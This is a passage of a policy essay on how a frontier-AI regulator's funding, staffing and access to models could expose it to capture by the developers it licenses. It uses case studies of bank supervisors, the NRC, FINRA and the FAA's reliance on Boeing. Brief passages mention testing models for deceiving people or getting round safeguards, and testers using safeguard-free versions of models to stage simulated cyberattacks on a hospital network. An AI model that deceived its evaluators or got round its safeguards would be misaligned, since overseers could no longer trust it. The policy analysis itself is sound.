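| Fee that follows the firm's choice of regulator | No | Yes |

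A levy protects a regulator against threats, but the regulator can still lose money by refusing a licence. A developer that loses its licence stops paying the levy, so the regulator's budget shrinks unless somebody else makes up the difference.

### What bank examiners did

American banking offers a useful comparison because state and federal supervisors apply the same rules to the same banks but get their money differently. State banking departments charge banks for supervision, roughly in proportion to their assets, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) do not charge for examinations.

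A weak bank might choose the charter with the gentler supervisor, so simply comparing the two groups' ratings would be misleading. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using a rule that followed from a 1994 law, the Riegle Act. Under the rule, state and federal examiners alternated at state-chartered banks every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Because the schedule was fixed, there was no reason to expect a bank to be in worse shape when the federal examiners arrived.

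Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (sound) to 5 (severe problems), which affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it may open branches or merge. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then undid some of these downgrades by upgrading more often. The gap appeared in every part of the rating but was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion. The true gap may be larger, because banks improved their balance sheets before federal examinations.

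The leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures. Among individual banks, a gap between past state and federal ratings that was one standard deviation wider was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of later becoming a "problem bank" (one rated 4 or 5). But leniency didn't vary randomly across states, so these figures don't show that it caused the failures.

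Agarwal and colleagues could not properly test whether supervisors who collected fees from banks were more lenient, because they had no data on the fees each state collected. They used bank size as a proxy, since larger banks pay more. State leniency grew by about 30% for each standard deviation increase in bank size, which is consistent with fees mattering. But the same pattern would be expected if state officials worried about local jobs, found large banks hard to understand, or feared that a large bank would switch charters. In some states, the fees may have gone into the general budget rather than to the supervisor.

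Other explanations had more support. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unemployment widened the gap by around 50%, so state examiners were most lenient when the local economy was weak. The gap was smaller in states that spent more on training examiners and in states with more experienced examiners. The researchers found no support for corruption, in which they included the revolving door. Examiners in the lenient states went on to jobs in finance less often. An earlier draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), listed capture by the industry among the explanations, which suggests that the evidence on motives was never very firm.

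The 2013 version also compared ratings across all banks and thrifts (savings banks that mostly lend for housing), including those with federal charters. Two federal agencies funded by fees from the institutions they supervised, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), also gave worse ratings than the states did. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rotation because the banks had chosen their supervisors, but it makes it unlikely that fee income alone separates soft supervisors from strict ones.

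Isolating the effect of fees would require comparing banks of the same size that pay different amounts. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) is about the link between bank supervisors' funding and their incentives. The paper received an invitation to revise and resubmit from *Management Science*, according to a CV on the FDIC's website. It is apparently still unpublished, since Manela's *Working papers* page, last updated in August 2025, lists it under "Not so working papers". Fees may explain some of the gap between state and federal examiners, but without a published estimate, nobody can say how much.

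### How one thrift came to pay a seventh of its regulator's income

A firm's ability to switch regulators matters most when a few firms provide much of a regulator's income, as happened at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Congress created the OTS in 1989, during the savings and loan crisis, and it charged thrifts according to their assets. Failures, mergers and changes of charter cut the number of thrifts it supervised from well over 2,000 to about 800 by 2008, while a few of the survivors grew very large. Washington Mutual, with about $300 billion in assets, provided as much as 15% of the agency's fee income between 2003 and 2008, according to a joint review by the inspectors general of the Treasury and the FDIC.

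The OTS could also gain fee-paying institutions from other regulators. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved its bank from the OCC to the OTS in March 2007. The industry the OTS regulated was shrinking, so the agency had an obvious interest in attracting such firms, and a reputation for harshness would not have helped.

OTS examiners criticised Washington Mutual's lending standards for years, but the agency kept the overall rating at 2 until early 2008 and resisted the FDIC's push for a lower one. In an email that Senate investigators later published, the agency's director called the company his "largest constituent". Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. Agarwal and colleagues recount that a congressional investigation put much of the blame on delayed corrective action and traced the delay to inconsistent oversight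 by the two agencies. The failure would have used up the whole deposit insurance fund if JPMorgan Chase had not taken over the assets.

The fees gave the OTS a motive to be lenient, but they don't prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Washington Mutual paid what the fee schedule required, and proving capture would also require evidence that the company used the money, or the possibility of leaving, to get softer treatment. There are more innocent explanations for the leniency, since the bank was profitable until late in the boom and many officials outside the OTS also underestimated the risk in mortgages.

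Congress abolished the OTS, and in 2011 most of its thrifts moved to the OCC. *The death of a regulator* finds that supervision of these thrifts then became stricter and that, despite this, their lending to small businesses rose by roughly 10%. But the OCC is also funded by fees, including fees from some very large banks, so fee funding alone can't explain why the OTS was softer. One plausible difference is that the OTS was small and losing members, so the departure of a single thrift could have put its survival in doubt. A new AI regulator with a handful of licensees would be more like the OTS than the OCC in this respect.

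### Compulsory payment in nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also gets almost all its money from the firms it licenses, but those firms have no other regulator to go to. Since 2021 a law has required it to recover nearly its whole budget from applicants and licensees, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. In recent years it has charged a little over $300 an hour for work on a particular plant, such as reviewing an application. Most of the rest comes from annual fees, which have lately been somewhat more than $5 million for a power reactor.

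Congress decides each year how much the NRC may spend, and the fees go to the Treasury to offset that sum rather than directly to the agency. The NRC sets the fees by a published rule on which anyone can comment. If a company doesn't pay, the NRC can charge interest and ultimately suspend or revoke its licence.

Constellation, the biggest operator, still pays over a tenth of the NRC's budget. It runs 21 of the country's 94 or so power reactors, so its annual fees alone come to more than $100 million. That share isn't far below Washington Mutual's share of the OTS's income. But Constellation can't move its reactors to a more accommodating regulator, and it can stop paying only by closing them. When a reactor does close, the NRC can spread most of the fees it paid over the remaining ones.

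The industry can still press Congress for lower fees. The law that took effect in 2021 also limits the annual fee for reactors, and the industry's trade association supported it. Such a cap protects companies from a wasteful agency, but it also restrains an agency that wants to inspect more. Barack Obama, as a presidential candidate in 2007, accused the NRC of being captured even though its licensees are required to pay fees. A levy prevents a licensee from threatening to withdraw its money, but the licensee can still try to influence the regulator in all the other ways.

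Congress could go further and break the link between an agency's fees and its budget. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2017–18 bill, H.R. 850, that would have sent most fees to the Treasury's general fund and had Congress fund the agencies through ordinary appropriations. A regulator funded this way would lose no funding by refusing a licence, but it would have no assurance that the fees collected for regulation would be spent on it.

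### Hassabis's Standards Body

The choice between these arrangements became a practical question for AI in July 2026, when Hassabis proposed an American Standards Body for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. The federal government would oversee the new body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

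A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it passed thresholds on benchmarks that the Standards Body would choose and keep updating. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would look for dangerous abilities, such as those in cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The scheme would then resemble product approval rather than fixed-term licensing of developers, but the same few companies would have to return for permission with every major model.

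Hassabis says the body would need substantial funding to attract excellent technical staff and pay for the computing power to test models on a large scale, and that the money would "likely mostly come from industry". The concern about staff is reasonable, because developers pay the relevant specialists very well. He doesn't say how much each developer would contribute or who would decide.

That omission matters most during the voluntary period. Unless a law made the payments compulsory from the start, they would work like dues in a voluntary association. A developer that disliked a test result could withhold its next model, stop contributing, or both. Doing so would bring bad publicity, particularly if being a "Frontier Lab" carried prestige, as Hassabis expects. But the body would be trying to show that its tests worked while the companies it tested could still withdraw, so it would have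 reason to avoid a serious quarrel with them during the years when it was setting its standards.

The labs would also help write those standards. Hassabis wants the first tests to be developed "in consultation with Frontier Labs", and the Standards Body to develop its own held-out tests later. Developers can't see a held-out test in advance, so they can't train a model to pass it. He accepts, then, that tests are less reliable when developers have seen them. But writing held-out tests takes money and specialists, and the labs would supply most of the money. They could delay the move to held-out tests without objecting to it, by arguing for a smaller budget.

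Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the proposal won praise from people it would regulate, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Elon Musk and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their support is weak evidence of a bad design, because the existing system had annoyed their companies too. It is still consistent with Stigler's theory that industries seek regulation that benefits them, and Axios mentions critics who fear rules that entrench the largest companies. Anthropic's rival framework would let the government block releases from the first day.

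The Trump administration was considering something similar. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in Claims Journal, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that in mid-July the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and the president had not yet seen it. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded or which tests it would run. The administration does not appear to have published or adopted the plan since.

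### What critics make of the FINRA model

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy think that a body modelled on FINRA could work but that industry funding creates an immediate conflict of interest. They compare this to companies paying credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds, a system that lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but would not let any AI company's money influence the definition of "safe".

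The comparison with credit ratings only partly fits. A company issuing bonds could choose among several rating agencies, so an agency that gave a low grade risked losing the next job to a competitor. Banks create the same problem by switching charters. A single Standards Body would have no competitor. The comparison would fit better if developers could choose from a list of approved private testers, and Hassabis does want third-party auditors to help with assessments.

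FINRA tries to guard against capture by giving public members more seats on its board than industry members. According to a Council on Foreign Relations paper, people still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own interests change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. Allies in Europe and Asia would also be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards, according to the same paper.

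FINRA's record is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), an analysis for Fortune, collects complaints that FINRA favours the brokerages that fund it. A former head of enforcement has said that the fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms on securities cases, found at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the "restricted" label, which FINRA has a new power to apply to high-risk brokerages. FINRA had applied it to none in the first year. However, SLCG used only public information, and FINRA may have been cautious with a new power rather than showing favouritism.

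There is also evidence against capture. Some brokerages want to be rid of FINRA, and firms that had captured their regulator would presumably want to keep it. A bill in Congress would move FINRA's powers to the SEC. In The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*, the head of a company that sells technology to the industry says every adviser and broker he has heard from would prefer to answer to the SEC directly because the SEC has fewer rules, though this is one man's impression.

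### Thousands of payers or four

FINRA has an advantage that an AI version would lack. About 3,200 brokerages belong to it, and the law requires almost any firm that deals in securities with the public to join. Frontier AI has only a few developers. Suppose that FINRA's members all paid the same amount, that four developers did likewise for a Standards Body, and that each organisation had a budget of $200 million a year:

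| | 3,200 equal payers | 4 equal payers |
|---|---|---|
| Each payer's contribution | $62,500 | $50 million |
| Share of income lost if one leaves | 0.03% | 25% |
| Rise in the others' bills to fill the gap | 0.03% | 33% |

Real brokerages don't pay equal amounts, and FINRA would lose much more revenue by expelling one of the largest than by expelling an average member. Still, it could expel almost any single firm with no noticeable effect on its budget. If the Standards Body expelled a firm, it would have to replace $50 million, enough to employ 125 technical staff for a year if each cost $400,000 in salary and overheads.

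If Tarn, the hypothetical developer, were one of the four, it wouldn't need to threaten anybody. The regulator's managers would know that refusing Tarn's renewal meant either dismissing colleagues or asking the other three developers for a third more money. Those three might resist, although they would probably gain customers from Tarn's departure.

Tarn could also contribute more than required. In the earlier calculation, a renewed licence was worth about $7.6 billion, so doubling its $50 million contribution for one year would pay off if it raised the chance of renewal by 0.7 percentage points. A regulator that accepted voluntary contributions on top of the standard charge would invite such payments, even if they were all public and unconditional.

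Payers can also act together more easily when there are few of them. Thousands of brokerages disagree about many things, and the small ones often complain that the rules suit the large ones. Four AI developers could settle on a common position with less difficulty, even while competing for customers. They might all agree that the tests were too slow, or that the regulator's budget should not grow next year. Stigler's argument about concentrated interests applies to the group as well as to each member.

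A legislature could reduce the damage from one firm's exit without giving up industry money. It could set the regulator's total budget in advance and divide it among the firms that hold licences, much as the NRC does with reactors. If Tarn left, the other three would automatically cover its share, though each would then pay a larger share of the budget. A levy on revenue from frontier models would be gentler on them. If Tarn's customers moved to its rivals, the rivals' revenue would rise, and the levy would raise about the same total at the same rate. It would fall short only if customers left the frontier market or switched to developers outside the levy.

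Another remedy is a reserve of one year's budget, which would let the Standards Body refuse a licence and still have time to adjust. But the four developers would have to pay for the reserve first, and a body that depended on voluntary dues would probably find it hard to ask for twice what it needed.

### Tax money has its own weakness

Taxpayers could pay for the regulator instead, so that its income would be the same whether it renewed Tarn's licence or refused it. But a legislature can also underfund a regulator, and Hassabis's supporters can cite the United States as an example. A Bloomberg Opinion column that Mint carried in September 2026 puts CAISI's annual budget at $10 million, even less than Third Way's figure of $15 million.

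The British case is more encouraging. The same column puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or nearly $90 million, which is roughly six to nine times CAISI's. It also says AISI got £240 million from the government in 2025, which is compatible with the annual figure if it covers more than three years. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. This weakens Hassabis's argument that a testing body needs industry's money to attract talent. It does less to answer his point about computing power, since AISI's budget is tiny next to what a single leading developer spends.

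The difference between the two institutes seems to come mostly from political choice. A country that can afford one can afford the other, and $90 million is a trivial part of the federal budget. But political choices change, and an agency that relies on annual appropriations has to persuade legislators again every year, while AISI's multi-year settlement gives it some protection. Developers can lobby those legislators to keep the agency's budget low, which outsiders would find harder to notice than a company withdrawing its dues.

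Public money also exposes a regulator to pressure from the government of the day. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months without giving a reason, when CAISI was believed to have lost influence to other parts of the government. Industry funding might have shielded CAISI from some of this, although an administration that oversees a self-regulatory organisation can also put pressure on its leaders.

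A compulsory levy at a rate set by law, with the regulator's budget fixed for several years, looks like the best compromise. It would raise enough money without letting any developer decide whether to pay. Four developers could finance an institute of AISI's size for about $22 million each, around 1% of the $2 billion a year that a licence was worth in the earlier example. They can afford this, and the public can fairly expect companies to pay for checks on their own products. Starting with voluntary payments is the worst option because it gives a few large payers the most leverage while the regulator is weakest.

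A well-funded institute would still need developers' cooperation, because developers that can't withhold their money can still withhold access to their models. AISI has no enforcement powers, and its relationships with the labs are voluntary. According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time.

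## When the licensee provides the regulator's staff

A levy can pay for experts, but training new ones takes time, and most existing ones already work for the developers. A regulator can draw on these people in three ways. It can take a developer's employees on secondment, a temporary posting after which they return to the company. It can delegate official checks to employees who stay at the company. Or it can hire them outright, knowing that some will later return to industry. Critics tend to call all three the revolving door, although the incentives differ a good deal.

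| | Secondment | Delegation | Changing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the person? | Often the firm, sometimes the regulator | The firm | The regulator |
| Who decides their next job? | The firm, which expects them back | The firm, through pay and promotion | Whoever hires them next, possibly a licensee |
| What do they learn? | How the regulator works, and perhaps rivals' secrets | The firm's product, in detail | The regulator's methods and weak points |
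| What can they leave out? | Problems at their own firm that nobody asks about | Doubts and test results that no rule makes them report | Awkward questions for a future employer |

### Secondment

Governments like secondment because it is quick. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes British schemes that bring private-sector specialists into government departments and a Canadian one that aims to place 50 outside leaders in the public service. Singapore also sends its civil servants to companies. A researcher who had trained frontier models could start work at an AI regulator within weeks and might spot a suspicious test result that a newcomer would miss.

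The knowledge she might take back with her is a risk, as a case from British tax policy illustrates. Large accountancy firms had lent staff to the Treasury to help with new tax rules, and in 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the firms for advising clients on how to use those rules to pay less tax. The firms replied that their staff gave technical advice and did not make policy. Even if that is true, someone who has worked on a rule knows where its gaps are.

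A secondee from Tarn would learn how the regulator chooses its tests and might see results for rivals' unreleased models. The regulator could keep her away from both, but then she couldn't do much testing. Keeping her off Tarn's own file would be easier, though her colleagues would be tempted to consult her informally because she would know more about Tarn than they did.

The firm can also withdraw its secondees. Suppose Tarn lent the regulator ten specialists who each cost $400,000 a year. The loan would be worth $4 million a year, more than a quarter of Third Way's estimate of CAISI's budget. If the postings ended shortly before the renewal decision, Tarn could take all ten people back without breaking any promise. Von Knebel warns that temporary help can make a regulator more dependent if the regulator doesn't build its own expertise, so secondees are probably most useful for training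 permanent staff.

### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing's engineers

The evidence on delegation is much better. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design in 2017 after delegating most of the checks to Boeing's employees. The main account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

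The FAA has let private individuals check aircraft on its behalf for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities elsewhere do the same. Under its older system, the FAA appointed each engineer itself, and the engineer had a regular contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a company can select and manage the people who act for the FAA. Boeing had and paid about 1,500 of these people, called authorised representatives. Its managers filtered what the representatives passed to the FAA's specialists, partly to avoid sending the agency too many questions.

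Under this scheme, Boeing first shows through tests and analysis that part of an aircraft meets the rules. An FAA engineer or an authorised representative then decides whether it does. Finally, the FAA reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the riskier items, and issues the type certificate. The FAA was meant to keep new and safety-critical features for its own engineers. It delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to figures the committee took from a timeline by the department's inspector general (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020).

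The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Boeing had more than 30 representatives for each person in that office. If the FAA had lost confidence in the representatives in 2016, it could not have taken back their work without delaying the aircraft or finding many more engineers.

The delegated work included safety documents for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). This software pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions to offset the effects of new, larger engines. It relied on a single sensor, and in both crashes a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful in March 2016 without telling the FAA office that oversaw it. Staff there learned of the change only after the first crash.

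### What Boeing's representatives left out

The committee describes four matters that representatives knew about and did not report to the FAA:

- In 2013, a representative approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing staff feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training.
- In 2016, a representative asked how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing found no breach of any requirement and made minor adjustments.
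- Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator. The pilot considered the outcome "catastrophic".
- In 2017, a representative knew that an alert about disagreement between sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft.

Boeing disputes the first item and points out that its staff had agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replies that the agreement covered only use inside the company.

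In most of these cases nobody had to lie. Representatives raised problems within Boeing, but colleagues explained them away, and no rule specifically required the representatives to tell the FAA about their concerns. A tougher penalty for false statements would therefore have achieved little.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about pressure, and more than 520 responded. Of these, 39% thought they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. Of all respondents, 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% understood how to report pressure, which doesn't really address how many had felt it or feared reporting it. Only about a third of the representatives responded, so the true rate could be higher or lower, but about 200 people had felt undue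 pressure even if none of the others had.

The FAA could remove a bad representative but seldom did. In one case under the older system, it took more than three years after first having concerns about an engineer to refuse to renew his appointment. Still, a former Boeing engineer told the Seattle Times that engineers under that system had expected to lose their livelihood if they didn't judge as the FAA would. He thought ODA had removed this check.

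### Whether the FAA was captured

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the FAA's poor oversight to regulatory capture. Some of its evidence would count under Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition. FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In an FAA staff survey, 56% of respondents from the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, although only a quarter of staff in the wider safety organisation replied.

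The worry was bipartisan. The Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions during the MAX's recertification. These were the FAA's own tests, so a regulator that takes work back from a company doesn't necessarily end the company's influence.

The Department of Transportation OIG was more restrained in its February 2021 audit, which found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process but that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing models. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The auditors concluded that Boeing's ODA did not ensure that representatives were independent enough. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*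 that they thought "much work remains" even after the changes the FAA had made.

Much of the MCAS failure happened because the FAA didn't know about a change to the system, and an agency can't deliberately go easy on a change it doesn't know about. The case for capture is stronger where FAA managers knew of a problem and overruled their own specialists. The FAA depended on Boeing throughout, because it couldn't certify Boeing's aircraft without Boeing's employees.

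Extensive delegation can coexist with very safe flying. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, and American airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. Delegation failed badly on the 737 MAX, where Boeing had a commercial reason to present a new feature as an old one. That failure is better evidence against delegating novel work than against delegation in general. But aviation's record offers little reassurance about AI, because each generation of models brings new abilities and regulators have nothing like aviation's decades of accident investigations to guide their tests.

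### What the FAA has delegated again

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act restored the FAA's power to approve individual representatives at large manufacturers, made interference with their work punishable by civil penalties, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. For certain novel features, the FAA must now check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating anything.

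These changes dealt with several of the failures, but Boeing still employs the representatives. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit in ways that reduced interference, but that managers could still retaliate against representatives through pay and furlough rankings.

Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. The FAA had also stopped Boeing's representatives from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. That September, Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternating weeks, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing issue all of them again. Airways stresses that this power covers individual aircraft,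 and that Boeing is not approving the designs again.

Like the rotation of state and federal bank examiners, the alternating weeks let the FAA compare its own results with Boeing's. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that an eight-month review found the results comparable. This is encouraging, but Boeing had a strong reason to be careful during a trial that would decide whether it got its powers back. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) reports that regaining the FAA's trust was crucial to Boeing's plans to build more aircraft. An AI regulator that delegated tests could continue this kind of comparison by repeating a random sample of them itself.

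The FAA argues, with some justification, that delegation frees its inspectors to look for problems earlier in production. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. FAA inspectors, not Boeing's representatives, were issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates at the time, and their final check had not caught the fault.

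### Officials who later join the industry

An official who later joins a licensee is on the public payroll while she regulates it. She might go easy on the company in the hope of a job, or she might be tough on it to show how capable she is, and there is evidence for both.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied American patent examiners in "From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?" (2018). They matched examiners' decisions to the firms that later hired them, mostly law firms that handle patent applications. They compared how examiners treated their future employers with how they treated other applicants, and with how their colleagues treated the same firms. Examiners' grant rates were roughly ten percentage points higher for their future employers. Examiners also favoured other firms that might plausibly have hired them, and the effect was strongest when firms were recruiting. The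 resulting patents attracted fewer citations, which suggests lower quality.

Ed deHaan and colleagues found mostly the opposite in "The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes" (2015). They followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by how much of the investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. Enforcement was generally tougher when the lawyers later moved to private law firms, though those based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. The SEC did not assign cases at random, so talented lawyers may have both won more and received better job offers.

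The two results are compatible because the two jobs create different incentives. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC wants someone who knows how to win such cases, and strict enforcement also brings it clients. A firm that files patent applications gains directly when an examiner approves one. Patent examiners also make thousands of routine decisions that few people look at, whereas an SEC lawyer's successes are public.

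An AI regulator would employ people in both positions. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw in Tarn's model has shown a skill that every developer wants. An official who decides whether Tarn's late incident reports justify a shorter licence has more discretion and less chance to impress anyone by being strict, so her position is closer to the patent examiner's. Timing may also matter, because research that von Knebel summarises found that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their last year in office.

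A $500,000-a-year job at Tarn could tempt an official earning $150,000, since it would bring her an extra $1.75 million over five years. Tarn could offer such jobs to 20 officials for about $35 million above their public salaries, less than a tenth of the $380 million that a five-point increase in its chance of renewal was worth in the earlier calculation. Tarn would also get 20 useful employees, so nobody could easily show that the offers were favours.

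### Who works at AISI and CAISI

The existing AI institutes seem to get industry expertise mainly by hiring former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. In 2024 the American institute that later became CAISI appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, as its head of AI safety. They knew from the inside how developers work, and an institute particularly needs that knowledge when it has no power to demand information.

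Joining AISI can mean a large pay cut. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but well below what leading developers pay experienced researchers. The gap probably selects for people who care about the work, but it also means most of them could earn more by going back to a developer. According to Mint, AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements but privately voice concern about the safety of new models, and many want more government intervention. This is a columnist's impression, but it is weak evidence against the idea that former lab employees simply bring their old employers' views with them.

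Shares can matter more than salaries, because a researcher who leaves a developer may keep a stake worth many years of public pay. American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. For a year after joining, they should normally stay out of matters in which a former employer is a party, unless the agency authorises their involvement. When the investor Ian Hogarth became the first chair of the British body that preceded AISI, the government said he would sell his personal holdings in companies building such models.

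Neither institute appears to have published detailed rules on when former lab employees must withdraw from an evaluation, or on secondments from developers. No frontier developer appears to have staff on secondment at either institute. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who would work inside the companies and so raise different problems.

Recusal (stepping aside from a decision) is easier in a large team. If an institute had 12 specialists in cyberattacks, three from each of four developers, it would lose three of them in each evaluation. If it had only four, one from each developer, it would lose just one, but that might be the only person who understood a particular kind of attack. If a government ruled out former lab employees for every post, as the Trump administration did with its first choice to lead CAISI, it would exclude many of the people best able to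 do the testing.

### Inspectors assigned to one developer

Hiring its own people also lets a regulator watch a developer continuously. Banks and nuclear plants can become dangerous between scheduled inspections, so American regulators assign staff to them permanently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. These supervisors read internal reports, question managers and can ask for almost any document. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Wills argues for a similar approach to AI.

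The case for ongoing inspection is fairly strong. Developers may use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them, and a test just before release would miss anything that went wrong in that time. A company can prepare for a fixed test more easily than for an inspector who might ask about anything. An inspector who has followed the same developer for a year is also more likely to notice when its safety team stops attending meetings or a routine report arrives late.

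Employing its own inspectors would be expensive for the regulator but not prohibitive. A team of 20 for each of four developers, at $400,000 a person, would cost $32 million a year. This is more than twice Third Way's figure for CAISI's entire budget, but a levy to fund it would come to only $8 million per developer. The inspectors could work mostly from the regulator's offices, as British bank supervisors do, and visit a developer when they needed to examine a model directly.

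The company would neither pay these inspectors nor decide on their promotion, but they might still adopt its views. Von Knebel describes three ways this happens: officials start to regard industry people as members of their own group, defer to them because of their status, or become loyal to them through personal relationships. The danger seems particularly high in AI, where inspectors and researchers may have studied together and may expect to work together again. However, many lab researchers are themselves worried about AI, so an inspector who identified with them might become stricter.

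Banking shows that the risk is real. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked Columbia professor David Beim to review its supervision. Staff told him that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one described seeing capture set in within three weeks. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, and they failed to stop the "London Whale" trades, which cost the bank more than $6 billion. Distant supervisors might not have done better, though, since they would have known even less about what was happening inside the banks.

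The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally moves a resident inspector after at most seven years, and Wills suggests no more than five for AI. Rotation has drawbacks when experts are scarce, because a new inspector needs time to learn how a developer works, and one who moves from Tarn to a rival takes knowledge of Tarn's secrets with them. Regulators can also examine the same issue at every developer at once, such as how quickly each reports incidents, which makes it easier to see when an inspector has grown too tolerant.

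When Tarn's licence came up for renewal, the inspectors would know its conduct better than anyone else at the regulator. But a harsh recommendation would also be a judgement on people they had worked with for years, and possibly on their own failure to act sooner. It would make sense for the inspectors to supply the evidence and for colleagues who had never been assigned to Tarn to recommend whether to renew.

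## When the licensee provides compute, model access and AI tools

A regulator can employ its own inspectors, but the models they inspect belong to the developers. A developer decides when outsiders first see an unreleased model, which version they see and how much they can use it. The regulator may also come to rely on a developer for its office work if its staff use the developer's models to summarise files, write code or grade test results.

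### What a frontier evaluation uses

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a hospital's computers. Its testers build a copy of a hospital network, connect the model to it and have it attack many times. They need a version without the safeguards that make it refuse such requests, because a model that refuses may still have the skill. Afterwards they read the logs to see where the model got stuck and ask the developer's engineers whether a different set-up would have helped.

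| What the testers need | Can they get it elsewhere? | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Computers for the simulated network and for open-weight models | Yes, from any large cloud company | Little, unless it had donated the computers |
| Use of a closed model | Only from the developer or its cloud partners | Cap the number of queries, slow them down or record them |
| Access before release | No | Hand the model over late, or not at all |
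| A version without safeguards | No, though testers can try to get round the safeguards | Refuse, or supply a weaker version |
| Logs and training records | No | Send a selection, or far too much |
| Engineers' help | Partly, from former employees | Answer slowly or narrowly |

A regulator could probably replace a licensee's computing power easily, but it usually can't run a closed model itself because developers rarely let anyone else hold the weights. A regulator with its own supercomputer could run the simulated hospital on it but would still have to send every query to Tarn, the hypothetical developer in the earlier examples.

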